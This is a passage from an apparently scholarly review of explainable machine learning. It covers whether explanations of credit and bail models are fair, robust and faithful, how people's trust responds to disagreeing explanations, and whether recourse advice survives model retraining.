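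Disclosure is a more promising remedy than compulsory agreement. Aïvodji and colleagues propose calculating the range of unfairness among all explanations that agree with the model to a given degree. If the range extends close to zero, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair, because the company could have found one even if the model were unfair. The range was wider for the census income data than for the reoffending data, which matches their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

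To address the choice among models, the lender could explain the model it uses and also publish the range of each feature's importance across the other good models. This would reveal the lender's freedom to choose, at least as well as a rule requiring agreement would, and the applicant would still receive a faithful explanation. The lender could still choose badly, or narrow the range by narrowing the set of models. Hancox-Li wants accountability to cover how a model is developed as well as the finished model. To support this, the lender could write down its selection criteria before looking at any explanations and keep the rejected models for an auditor.

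### Explanations that people take as justifications

Hancox-Li's second argument applies even to a lender that chose its model innocently. Citing Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, he notes that an explanation of a decision can also serve to justify it, particularly when a request has been refused. An applicant who reads "your income was too low" may conclude that the refusal was reasonable. We expect justifications to rest on real patterns. For example, people who repaid past loans on time are in circumstances that make them likely to do so again. An explanation that changes from one good model to the next may not reflect any such pattern. Hancox-Li adds that if he received one explanation when perhaps a hundred others would have served just as well, he would feel that someone was withholding crucial information.

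One objection is that an accurate explanation of the model used is enough, because the lender rejected the other models during development and they played no part in the decision. Hancox-Li accepts this for some audiences. Experienced data scientists know that developers try many models, and that a model without race among its inputs may use a combination of other inputs that stands in for race. They might find full disclosure excessive. But for people without this background who want to understand a decision about their own lives, he considers a single explanation "a form of miseducation".

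The opposing view is right about what caused the refusal. Hancox-Li goes too far in calling the explanations from other models equally good explanations of the outcome, because they explain why those models would have refused her.

However, he is right about the justification. "Your income lowered your score by 20 points" describes the model, so it only has to be faithful. "People with your income are less likely to repay" is a claim about borrowers, which requires agreement among models and evidence that the records are sound. The lender can keep the two apart by adding, "Other models that predict equally well would have given your short time in the job as the main reason." Researchers would need to test on people whether applicants understand this.

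Applicants may care more about another omission. Hancox-Li assumes that the other good models would probably have reached the same decision, but Ganesh and colleagues emphasise that good models can also disagree in their predictions. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000, owes £11,000 and has spent five years in her job. She scores 47 under the lender's first formula, which refuses her, and 50 under the second, which approves her. Her refusal depended on which of two equally accurate models the lender chose. This is a lack of model robustness, and comparing explanations would not reveal it if both formulas gave the same main reason.

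### Whether similar people are owed similar explanations

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the principle of individual fairness, which Aïvodji and colleagues summarise as requiring consistent decisions for similar individuals. Replacing "decisions" with "explanations" turns the principle into a demand for input stability, which may seem just as compelling.

Suppose the lender's model includes the 12-point deduction described earlier. Ana and Beth each earn £37,000 and have two years in the job, so the deduction applies to them if they owe more than £10,000. Ana owes £9,900, scores 52.3 and gets the loan. Beth owes £10,100, scores 39.7 and doesn't. Beth has a reasonable complaint under individual fairness, because owing £200 more than Ana lowered her score by 12.6 points and lost her the loan.

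Beth's complaint is about the model, and a faithful explanation helps her make it because it includes a deduction that doesn't apply to Ana. An explanation method that gave Ana and Beth almost the same attributions would satisfy input stability but hide that deduction. If the lender replaced the sudden deduction with a gradual one, both their scores and their faithful explanations would become similar. So individual fairness supports a requirement on the model, and it supports input stability only where the model treats people alike.

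Explanations raise a separate fairness problem when differences between them come from the explainer. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but LIME's random sampling leads the lender to tell one to increase her income and the other to reduce her debt. If only the first piece of advice would work, the second applicant is worse off through bad luck. Nothing about her or the model justifies this, so equal treatment requires repeatable explanations. Equal treatment also counts against differences that arise only because LIME put two nearly identical people in different bins.

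### Explanations of lower quality for some groups

Equal treatment can also mean that no group receives worse explanations than another. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the name of the hospital. Its explanations reveal this for male patients, but for female patients they list fever and heart rate instead. Doctors would learn to distrust the model's predictions for men but keep following its mistakes for women.

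Dai and colleagues tested for such differences between men and women in the German Credit data and in records of student performance, and between two racial groups in COMPAS. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset and applied six explanation methods. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference.

| Property | Significant differences |
|---|---|
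| Faithfulness, by changing features the explanation calls unimportant | 11 of 36 |
| Faithfulness, compared with the model's known weights | 2 of 18 |
| Number of features with noticeable importance | 11 of 36 |
| Input stability | 5 of 36 |
| Repeatability | 1 of 36 |

Dai and colleagues mention no correction for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about two significant results in 36 tests, so the evidence for unequal faithfulness is much stronger than the evidence for unequal stability. Four of the five differences in stability came from the COMPAS dataset. Dai and colleagues write that 80% of the five, or four, occurred with neural networks, but their table lists only three.

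Dai and colleagues argue that unequal faithfulness or repeatability between groups always points to a problem with the explanation method, while unequal stability may come from the model. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient of a predicted probability p is the feature's weight times p(1 − p), so it depends on the prediction. If one group's predictions lie mostly near 0.5 and another's mostly near 0.8, their gradients will respond differently to the same noise, even though the same formula applies to everyone. The gap still matters because less stable explanations leave a group more exposed to errors in its data, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out.

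Balagopalan and colleagues studied only faithfulness, which they measured as agreement between a black box and the simple model that explains it. They used census records, law students' bar exam results, intensive-care records and data on reoffending. For LIME, agreement in the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average. The largest shortfall was for a neural network's predictions about law students from five racial groups. On the intensive-care and reoffending data, the shortfall was always below one point. When they used one simple model to explain the entire black box, the shortfall ranged from 0 to 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

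The size of a gap between groups depends on the measure. For the neural network trained on census data, LIME's rate of agreement differed between men and women by 20.6 points. When Balagopalan and colleagues instead measured how well LIME ranked the people the network accepted above those it rejected, the difference was 3 points. SHAP necessarily had no gap when it used all the features, because its values always add up to the exact prediction. This doesn't establish that SHAP divides the prediction among the features equally well for every group.

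Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. They estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions in a typical year, when over 60,000 people apply to American law schools. They based the officer's reactions on user studies of a different task and stressed that the simulation rests on strong assumptions.

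Newer studies suggest that such gaps are common enough to check for but not inevitable. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) examined a model that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The model's accuracy varied much more between demographic groups than its saliency maps, which were highly consistent across all groups. But the comparison included only correctly classified images, so explanations of the model's mistakes might still differ between groups.

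Large language models can introduce differences between demographic groups when they write explanations in prose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explanation quality varies by group, although it measures faithfulness only by a rough proxy. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes two causes. The models make factual errors about particular feature values regardless of the person's group, but those values are more common in some groups. The tone and the choice of features to mention depend mainly on whether the prompt discloses the protected attribute, such as sex, and on its value. Deleting the attribute from the prompt might therefore make the tone more equal without making the explanations equally faithful.

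### When every good model uses the same proxy

An explanation can be faithful, equally good for every group and identical across all accurate models, and still hide unfairness. Suppose a lender's data don't include race, but 80% of one racial group live in the north of a city and 80% of another live in the south. If every accurate model deducts 10 points for a southern postcode, the first group loses 2 points on average and the second loses 8. The explanations all include the postcode but not race, so they don't show this difference between the groups.

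Such proxies are easy to find in real data. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict people's protected group from the other features with good accuracy in all four of their datasets.

Agreement among models makes the deduction look more legitimate because it suggests that they have found a real pattern. But suppose the lender used to charge higher interest in the south, and more borrowers there defaulted as a result. The pattern would be real, and any accurate model trained on these records would be likely to find it, so training more models would only confirm it. The lender would still be penalising the second group for the effects of its own past pricing.

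Disagreement between good models would be more useful, because if one predicted equally well without the postcode, the lender would know it could drop the deduction without losing accuracy. A lender that wants to treat both groups fairly therefore has a reason to search for good models that disagree with the one it uses.

If the lender finds none, it has to ask why people in the south default more often. The records alone may not settle this, since they could look the same whether high interest caused the defaults or borrowers there had less secure jobs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that nobody can determine from observational data whether explanations are fair without making causal assumptions. The lender could start by comparing northern and southern borrowers who paid the same interest rate and had similar jobs.

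## How people respond to explanations that disagree

An explanation can make people trust a model more, but that trust is warranted only if the explanation helps them trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A loan officer who starts following the lender's model in every case because it now comes with explanations will also follow all of its mistakes.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional language model. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

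| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow the model more whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow its right answers more and its wrong answers less. But if the model had been right 90% of the time, people would have answered about 72% of questions correctly with explanations and 69% with sources. Greater trust can therefore improve decisions when the model is accurate enough, even if it doesn't help people catch mistakes.

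Requiring explanations to be robust can be worthwhile even if it doesn't increase trust. Suppose the lender's officers learn that its second formula, which is just as accurate, gives a different main reason for the same refusal. They may trust the model less as a guide to why borrowers default, and they would be right to. In an experiment that measures only whether trust rises, this justified drop would look like a failure.

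Explanations sometimes help people match their trust to a model's accuracy. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model. Explanations that resembled human reasoning did not raise trust in general, but did when the model was accurate.

### Three explanations of one biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether people would trust a model they would reject if they could see how it worked. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the American bail process in depth and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with it. Judges deciding on bail must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime before trial.

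First, the students looked at 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and said which ones a model should use. They unanimously rejected race and gender. The features they most wanted were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. The model was a set of readable if-then rules and was 83% accurate.

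They also built three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that imitates its predictions. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
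|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Omitted | Omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Omitted | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations imitated the model almost equally well, so differences in accuracy can't account for the differences in trust. The reasons students gave were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw the first or third explanation still trusted the model.

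Each group had about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise. The 9.1% and the 10% probably represent one person each. The gap between these two groups and the other two is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that trust rose when race and gender were left out than that it rose further when the court record was added.

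The paper proves that an explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still mention the wrong feature. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a model uses only the second, which people consider unacceptable to use. An explanation that uses only the first will match the model's prediction for every person but leave out the unacceptable feature. Proxies such as postcode make this possible in real data.

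Requiring explanations to agree would not necessarily have protected the students. The first and third explanations both show no role for race or gender, so someone who saw both might have felt even more confident.

In a separate test, six of the original 47 students could explore several explanations with an interactive tool, and only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people the true share who would trust it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The tool also let users ask how the model treated defendants of different races, and the single explanation that included race had lowered trust just as much. The low trust may therefore have come from learning about race rather than from seeing several explanations.

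### What data scientists do when methods disagree

The law students could not have known that other explanations existed, whereas data scientists often compare several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into explanations that disagreed.

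Krishna and colleagues also asked the data scientists what they count as a disagreement. Of them, 21 counted a difference in which features rank highest, 19 a difference in whether a top feature raises or lowers the prediction, 18 a difference in the order of the top features, and 16 a difference in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost none compared the values themselves, because 24 considered values from different methods not directly comparable.

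The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to the SHAP and gradient explanations for the refused loan applicant. SHAP gave −20 for income, −6 for debt and −16 for years in the job, and the gradient gave 2, −3 and 4. The first four measures use each method's top two features, picked by size regardless of sign.

| Measure | What it counts | SHAP and gradient |
|---|---|---|
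| Feature agreement | Top features in common | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in common with the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Top features in common with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features in common with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.33 |

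By these measures the disagreement is severe, although both explanations are correct. The SHAP value for years in the job is negative because her short time there lowered her score, while the gradient is positive because more time would raise it.

Krishna and colleagues used their measures to compare six explanation methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For models trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other. The first pair describes slopes, and the second also takes into account the feature's value, so much of this disagreement probably arises because the pairs measure different things. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because the researchers used enough samples for the explanations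 to stabilize.

Explanation methods usually disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the features were large regions or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

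Some of the apparent agreement is due to chance. The COMPAS analysis used the top five of seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average, so a feature agreement of 71% would be no better than chance.

Krishna and colleagues then surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry (the paper's introduction gives the total as 24). Each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. In 68% of cases, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient × input in 7.0%.

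Their reasons had little to do with the model being explained. In about a third of cases they preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In 23% they said LIME or SHAP suited tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky if the explanation is supposed to reveal something unexpected. In the bail experiment, the third explanation matched what the law students wanted to see and misled them more than any other.

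Of the 19 people who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered explanations that disagreed. Seven of them settled the disagreement with personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and five described no way of settling it. Only two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, is based on 12 of these 14 people.

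One interviewed data scientist described two explanations of a loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Someone who reasons this way and then picks an explanation by intuition will trust the model whenever at least one method returns an explanation that looks sensible.

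### Experiments that change the explanation

Few experiments vary the consistency of explanations while keeping the predictions the same. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) comes closest to testing model agreement. Wang and Yin recruited American workers through the online job site Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In another, participants predicted whether borrowers would default, a subject people have more opinions about.

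In the mushroom experiment, participants judged 15 mushrooms with the help of a model's advice and the two features that SHAP ranked highest. The researchers then announced that the model had been updated, and participants judged 15 more. All three groups received the same predictions but different explanations. In one group, the new model's explanations named the same features as the old model's would have. In the other two, an average of 60% and 10% of the features were the same.

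Participants in both experiments noticed when the explanations changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan experiment, it did affect the trust they reported. Reported trust and satisfaction tended to rise when the new reasons fitted common knowledge about borrowers better than the old ones, and to fall when they fitted it worse. Much of people's apparent dislike of inconsistency may therefore be a dislike of explanations that contradict their beliefs.

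Kim and colleagues studied a different inconsistency, contradictions within a single explanation. Three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed the wrong answer less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

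However, these contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three questions, and each included facts that pointed to the right answer. Participants may have responded to those facts rather than to the inconsistency. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so we can't tell from this experiment whether inconsistency would also make people reject good advice. The explanations are also arguments for an answer, not reports of how the model produced it, so their contradictions aren't evidence about the robustness of feature attributions.

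People can respond differently to explanations even when the content is identical. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) compared displays based on LIME, SHAP and attention, the weights that some language models give to words. All three were designed to give the same output, yet people agreed with the fact-checker less when they saw the attention display. It used a single colour, whereas the others also showed whether a word counted for or against the claim. Requiring the methods to agree would not remove this difference.

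People also do not seem to favour the more stable methods. In *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which used the German Credit data and one other dataset, participants generally trusted LIME's explanations most, although LIME did badly in several of the stability experiments described earlier. They also tended to rate LIME favourably for fairness, but by objective measures it had made their decisions less fair. Readers cannot tell from a single explanation whether a slightly different input would have produced a different one.

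### Whether users' dislike justifies a requirement

People's dislike of inconsistent explanations does not by itself show that explanations must be robust. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) calls robustness particularly valuable because people expect similar cases to have similar reasons, though he cites no study for this. The expectation is plausible, but it can be wrong for a particular model, such as the decision tree that splits at three years in the job.

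People can also dislike inconsistency that does them no harm. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* reports that inconsistently structured answers from an AI tutor put trust at risk but did not affect performance. This is a good reason to structure the answers more consistently, but it does little to justify requirements on the model itself.

If the goal were to satisfy users, the lender could do so without improving its explanations. It could show each person only one explanation, or give everyone the same reason. It could also train its model so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. If this makes the model simpler, the methods may agree because a simpler model leaves less room for their explanations to differ. Developers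 would still have to check that the explanations the methods agree on are faithful.

People may trust a stable explanation that is wrong, as they trusted the misleading explanations of the bail model, but they don't always. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants tended to favour their own intuitive choices. False explanations are probably most dangerous when they agree with what people already believe.

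A better argument for robustness is based on users' mistakes rather than their preferences. An officer who sees only one of the lender's formulas may wrongly conclude that income is the main difference between good and bad borrowers, whether or not she likes the explanation. Schuster and Boge's argument for agreement between methods and Hancox-Li's argument for agreement between models don't depend on users' preferences either.

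Wang and Yin found that participants noticed when a model's reasons had changed but kept following the model. This is arguably a reason for developers to check robustness themselves, since participants' reactions would not have stopped a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites similar evidence that people often keep trusting a system after an update that makes it worse. But changed reasons do not always mean a worse model, so participants may have been right to keep following it.

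An experiment could test the argument by varying stability and faithfulness separately. Each of four groups of loan officers would see explanations that are stable and faithful, stable but unfaithful, faithful but unstable, or neither. The researchers would count how often the officers catch the model's mistakes and record what they conclude about borrowers. If stability helped only when the explanations were faithful, requiring stability alone would make no sense.

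### One explanation, several, or a range

People who see several explanations can notice that a single one left something out, as the six students with the interactive tool may have done. They can also choose the one they like best, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. An applicant with less training would probably find the choice harder. If the lender sent her both the SHAP value and the gradient, she would read −16 and 4 for the same feature and might reasonably think one was a mistake.

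The lender could avoid this by stating which question each explanation answers. An applicant can easily read "Your two years in the job lowered your score by 16 points compared with the average applicant" together with "each further year would add 4 points". Giving several explanations is most useful when they answer different questions or reveal something a person would object to, such as the use of race.

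A range can show compactly that good models disagree. Across the lender's two formulas, the applicant's income lowers her score by 15 to 20 points, and her time in the job lowers it by 16 to 20. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so neither feature is clearly the main reason across good models. But the lender used the first formula to refuse her, and under that formula the numbers are 20 and 16, so the ranges should accompany those numbers.

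Evidence on how people use uncertainty comes mostly from studies of uncertainty about predictions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), showing people the model's confidence affected how their trust varied from case to case, but showing them a local explanation did not. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) report that longer explanations made people overestimate a language model's accuracy, and that matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced this overestimation. Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped. People might respond differently to a range of reasons, because a prediction can be quite certain even when the reasons for it vary between models.

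Some doubt may be useful if it makes people check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI less tended to use its explanations less and the underlying evidence more. These correlations were small (0.26 between trust and use of explanations) and don't show that lowering trust would make people check more. A lender that reveals disagreement between explanations should also give its loan officers something to check, such as the applicant's file and the model's predictions for similar people.

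### Who took part and what they decided

Interviews are a good way to find out what practitioners regard as disagreement and how they deal with it. Experiments can also establish that changing an explanation changes trust. Neither can establish whether an explanation is faithful, which requires tests on the model. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' survey had to assume that the model's prediction was correct, so their choices can't show whether their trust would have fallen when the model was wrong.

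Many of the samples are small. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 70% and 88%, Lakkaraju and Bastani would have needed roughly 75 students in each group instead of ten. The larger online experiments are less affected by this problem, but their participants had little at stake. In the mushroom experiment, Wang and Yin paid a bonus of four cents per correct decision, and only to participants who got at least 55% right. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant, or a loan officer deciding whether to lend, has more at stake and may read an explanation more carefully.

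People's reported trust may also differ from their behavior, as in Wang and Yin's loan experiment, where changed explanations affected only reported trust. Researchers don't always agree on what the questionnaires measure. *Show me the evidence* calls its ratings trust, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.26 but interprets the ratings as "subjective reliance".

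Results from one audience may not apply to another. In *CX-ToM* (2021), which tested explanations of image recognition, experts had more justified trust with layer-wise relevance propagation (51.1%) than with LIME (42.1%), while non-experts had more with LIME (46.1%) than with layer-wise relevance propagation (31.1%).

These studies mostly leave out the people affected by the decisions. The law students judged a bail model, but no defendants did, and the participants in the loan experiment took the lender's role. This omission matters especially for inconsistency, because a loan officer who reads hundreds of explanations can notice when they change, while a refused applicant usually gets one letter and may learn that the reasons have changed only if she applies again.

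## Credit decisions, recourse and the law

A refused applicant may need months to earn more or pay off a debt. If the lender retrains its model in that time, she can be refused again even if the explanation she acted on was faithful to the old model.

### Advice that stops working

The applicant scored 32 under the lender's formula, 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in the job, and needed 50. Suppose the letter advises her to cut her debt from £12,000 to £6,000, which would bring her to exactly 50. She sells her car, pays off £6,000 within a month and applies again. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained the model on newer records and obtained

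score = 2 × income − 2 × debt + 4 × years in the job − 10

She now scores 60 − 12 + 8 − 10 = 46, and the lender refuses her again. The average applicant scores 74 under both models, so the new one isn't stricter in general. Without the repayment, she would have scored 34 under the new model and 32 under the old one. But each £1,000 she repays now adds 2 points instead of 3, so she would have had to pay off £8,000.

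Advice to raise her income to £39,000 would still have worked under the new model, giving her a score of 52. Mishra and colleagues point out that other features can change while a person acts on an explanation. If she had taken a year to pay off the £6,000, her third year in the job would have added the missing 4 points.

A loan applicant needs the advice she was given to keep working after the model is retrained. This is a weaker demand than requiring the old and new models to give the same explanation. If retraining lowers the income she needs from £39,000 to £38,000, the explanation changes, but someone who followed the old advice would still get the loan.

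The lender could have looked for advice that works under both versions, such as paying off £8,000, but this would cost her £2,000 more. The closest option that works under both may also involve a different feature. In the earlier example where people's debts varied widely, the letter mentioned debt because paying off £6,000 had a distance of 0.6, compared with 0.75 for a £9,000 raise. If the advice has to work under both versions, the distance for the debt option rises to 0.8, so the letter mentions the raise instead. The applicant may well disagree with that ranking, because she can sell her car to pay off debt but can't decide her own salary.

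Alternatively, the lender could promise to judge her second application by the old formula. Then she would pay off only £6,000, and the lender would bear the risk that the old formula is out of date.

### How often advice fails after retraining

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how often advice still works after a model is updated. They trained a model, generated advice for people it rejected, trained a second model on changed data, and checked whether the second model would accept those people if they had followed the advice exactly. For the German Credit dataset, the changed data were a later version with coding errors corrected. They also used records of 2,102 small business loans in California from 1989 to 2012, where the data changed over time.

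They compared existing methods with their own, ROAR, which looks for the advice x″ that minimises

max over δ of [ loss(w + δ, x″) ] + λ × cost(x, x″)

Here w stands for the weights of a linear model, δ for a small change to them, and the loss is high when the changed model would reject x″. At each step, ROAR finds the change in the weights that most increases the loss for the current advice, then adjusts the advice to reduce the loss under that change. For a neural network, ROAR first uses LIME to approximate the network near the applicant with a linear model.

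The table compares ROAR with the ordinary counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues. The cost is the sum of the changes in all features, with numerical features on a common scale.

| Data and model | Ordinary advice that still works | Its cost | ROAR advice that still works | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| German Credit, neural network | 47% | 0.55 | 72% | 1.83 |
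| Small business loans, logistic regression | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Small business loans, neural network | 52% | 3.78 | 97% | 4.90 |

On German Credit, lasting advice cost about three times as much. The third row shows a lower cost for lasting advice than for ordinary advice only because the ordinary search missed options with much lower costs. Another method, built for linear models, found advice for the same loans at a cost of 1.50, but only 16% of that advice still worked. This fits *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), which proves a trade-off between the cost of recourse and the chance that an update will invalidate it. The lowest-cost advice takes people just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so a small shift of the boundary can return them to the refusal side.

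Some of the failures have nothing to do with retraining. For the neural network on German Credit, 22% of ROAR's advice did not work even on the original model, probably because the linear model from LIME was unfaithful to the network.

Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra change their advice requires, but the limit is too loose to reassure an applicant. For it to hold with 95% probability, one of its terms must be about 1.2 times the largest possible distance between two people.

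An applicant can't use the percentages to work out how likely her own advice is to fail. The 54% in the first row has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The small business loans span more than two decades. A lender that retrains every few months would probably see smaller changes, and in tests on synthetic data, more advice survived smaller changes. ROAR's advice can also fail when changes are larger. On records from two Portuguese schools, only 67% of its advice for a logistic regression still worked.

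### Advice that works for every good model

ROAR protects against small changes to one model's weights, but equally good models can have very different weights. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for advice that works across the whole Rashomon set. They approximate the set by an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around the best model's weights. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change a lot without much loss of accuracy, and short in the others. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a person with features x is

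best model's score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

where ε is the extra error that a good model may have, and H measures how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from the best ones. ElliCE recommends the smallest change for which this lowest score is still high enough.

The earlier example with two correlated features illustrates the formula. The best model was a + b, and 2a and 2b were almost as good. Suppose that someone with a = 0 and b = 0 needs a score of 2. Under the best model, she could raise both features by 1 or raise a alone by 2. If good models are those with at most 5% more error than the best, the lowest score any of them gives her is 1.54 for raising both features and −0.05 for raising a alone. If she raises both by 1.3, every good model accepts her. No increase in a alone is enough, because some good models ignore a. Good models disagree about how much weight to give each feature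 but agree fairly well about the sum of a and b, so advice must change both features to stay valid when one good model replaces another.

For linear models, ElliCE's advice also has input stability, because the set of people whom every good model accepts is convex. Fokkema and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this kind of case. The guarantee doesn't extend to the inputs of a neural network.

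Turbal and colleagues tested the advice on three sets of neural networks whose training error was close to the original network's. They made the first set by retraining with new random seeds, the second by disturbing the weights at random, and the third with disturbances chosen to do the most damage. Advice counted as successful only if it worked for every network in the set. These are the results on FICO, a dataset of home equity credit applications, compared with an earlier robust method, T:Rex.

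| Test networks | ElliCE advice that works | Distance | T:Rex advice that works | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | 100% | 3.53 | 83% | 3.12 |
| Random disturbances | 100% | 4.91 | 1% | 3.07 |
| Harmful disturbances | 100% | 5.06 | 0% | 2.77 |

Applicants have to move 13% further than with T:Rex to be safe against new seeds, and 83% further to be safe against harmful disturbances. On German Credit, both methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, at similar distances. The comparison includes only methods designed to be robust, so it doesn't show how much further an applicant has to move than she would with ordinary advice. It includes ROAR on a medical dataset, where 86% of ROAR's advice stayed valid under new seeds but only 31% did under harmful disturbances.

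ElliCE's guarantee covers models that fit the original data well, so if the lender retrains on new data, the best model may lie outside the ellipsoid. Turbal and colleagues also trained the test networks on a separate part of each dataset, and ElliCE still did at least as well as the competing methods. But two parts of one dataset probably differ less than loans made ten years apart. The guarantee also doesn't help if the lender raises the required score from 50 to 60.

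Lasting advice is useless if the applicant can't follow it. One applicant in the German Credit data had asked for 10,127 marks over 48 months. The lasting advice from ElliCE that required the smallest change included being 54 instead of 44. After the researchers ruled out changes to age and other fixed features, the advice was to borrow 7,073 marks over about 35 months and register a telephone.

### When many people follow the same advice

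Registering a telephone doesn't make anyone more likely to repay a loan. Suppose 90% of a lender's 1,000 past borrowers with a registered telephone repaid, compared with 70% of those without one. The lender approves applicants from groups that repay at least 85% of the time, so it advises those it refuses to register a telephone. A thousand of them do so and get loans, but still only 70% repay. Now 1,600 of the 2,000 borrowers with a telephone have repaid, which is 80%. After the model is retrained on these records, the lender refuses the next applicant who follows the advice, along with applicants who had a telephone all along.

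In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice "performative" because it can change the data from which the next model learns. They distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that are effects of it. In their example, a master's degree makes someone a better software engineer, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is a sign of existing skill. If many applicants use a program to fake that activity, it no longer indicates skill.

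Researchers compared ordinary counterfactuals with two methods that use a causal model. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that will probably change the prediction, while improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest one that will probably make the person qualified. In a simulation based on college admission data, people followed the advice, and the researchers then retrained the model partly on the results. The acceptance rate of those who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse.

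This is an extreme case, because each simulation had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues made the effect easier to change so that the first two methods would recommend changing it. A lender whose advice mostly concerned income and debt might see a much smaller drop.

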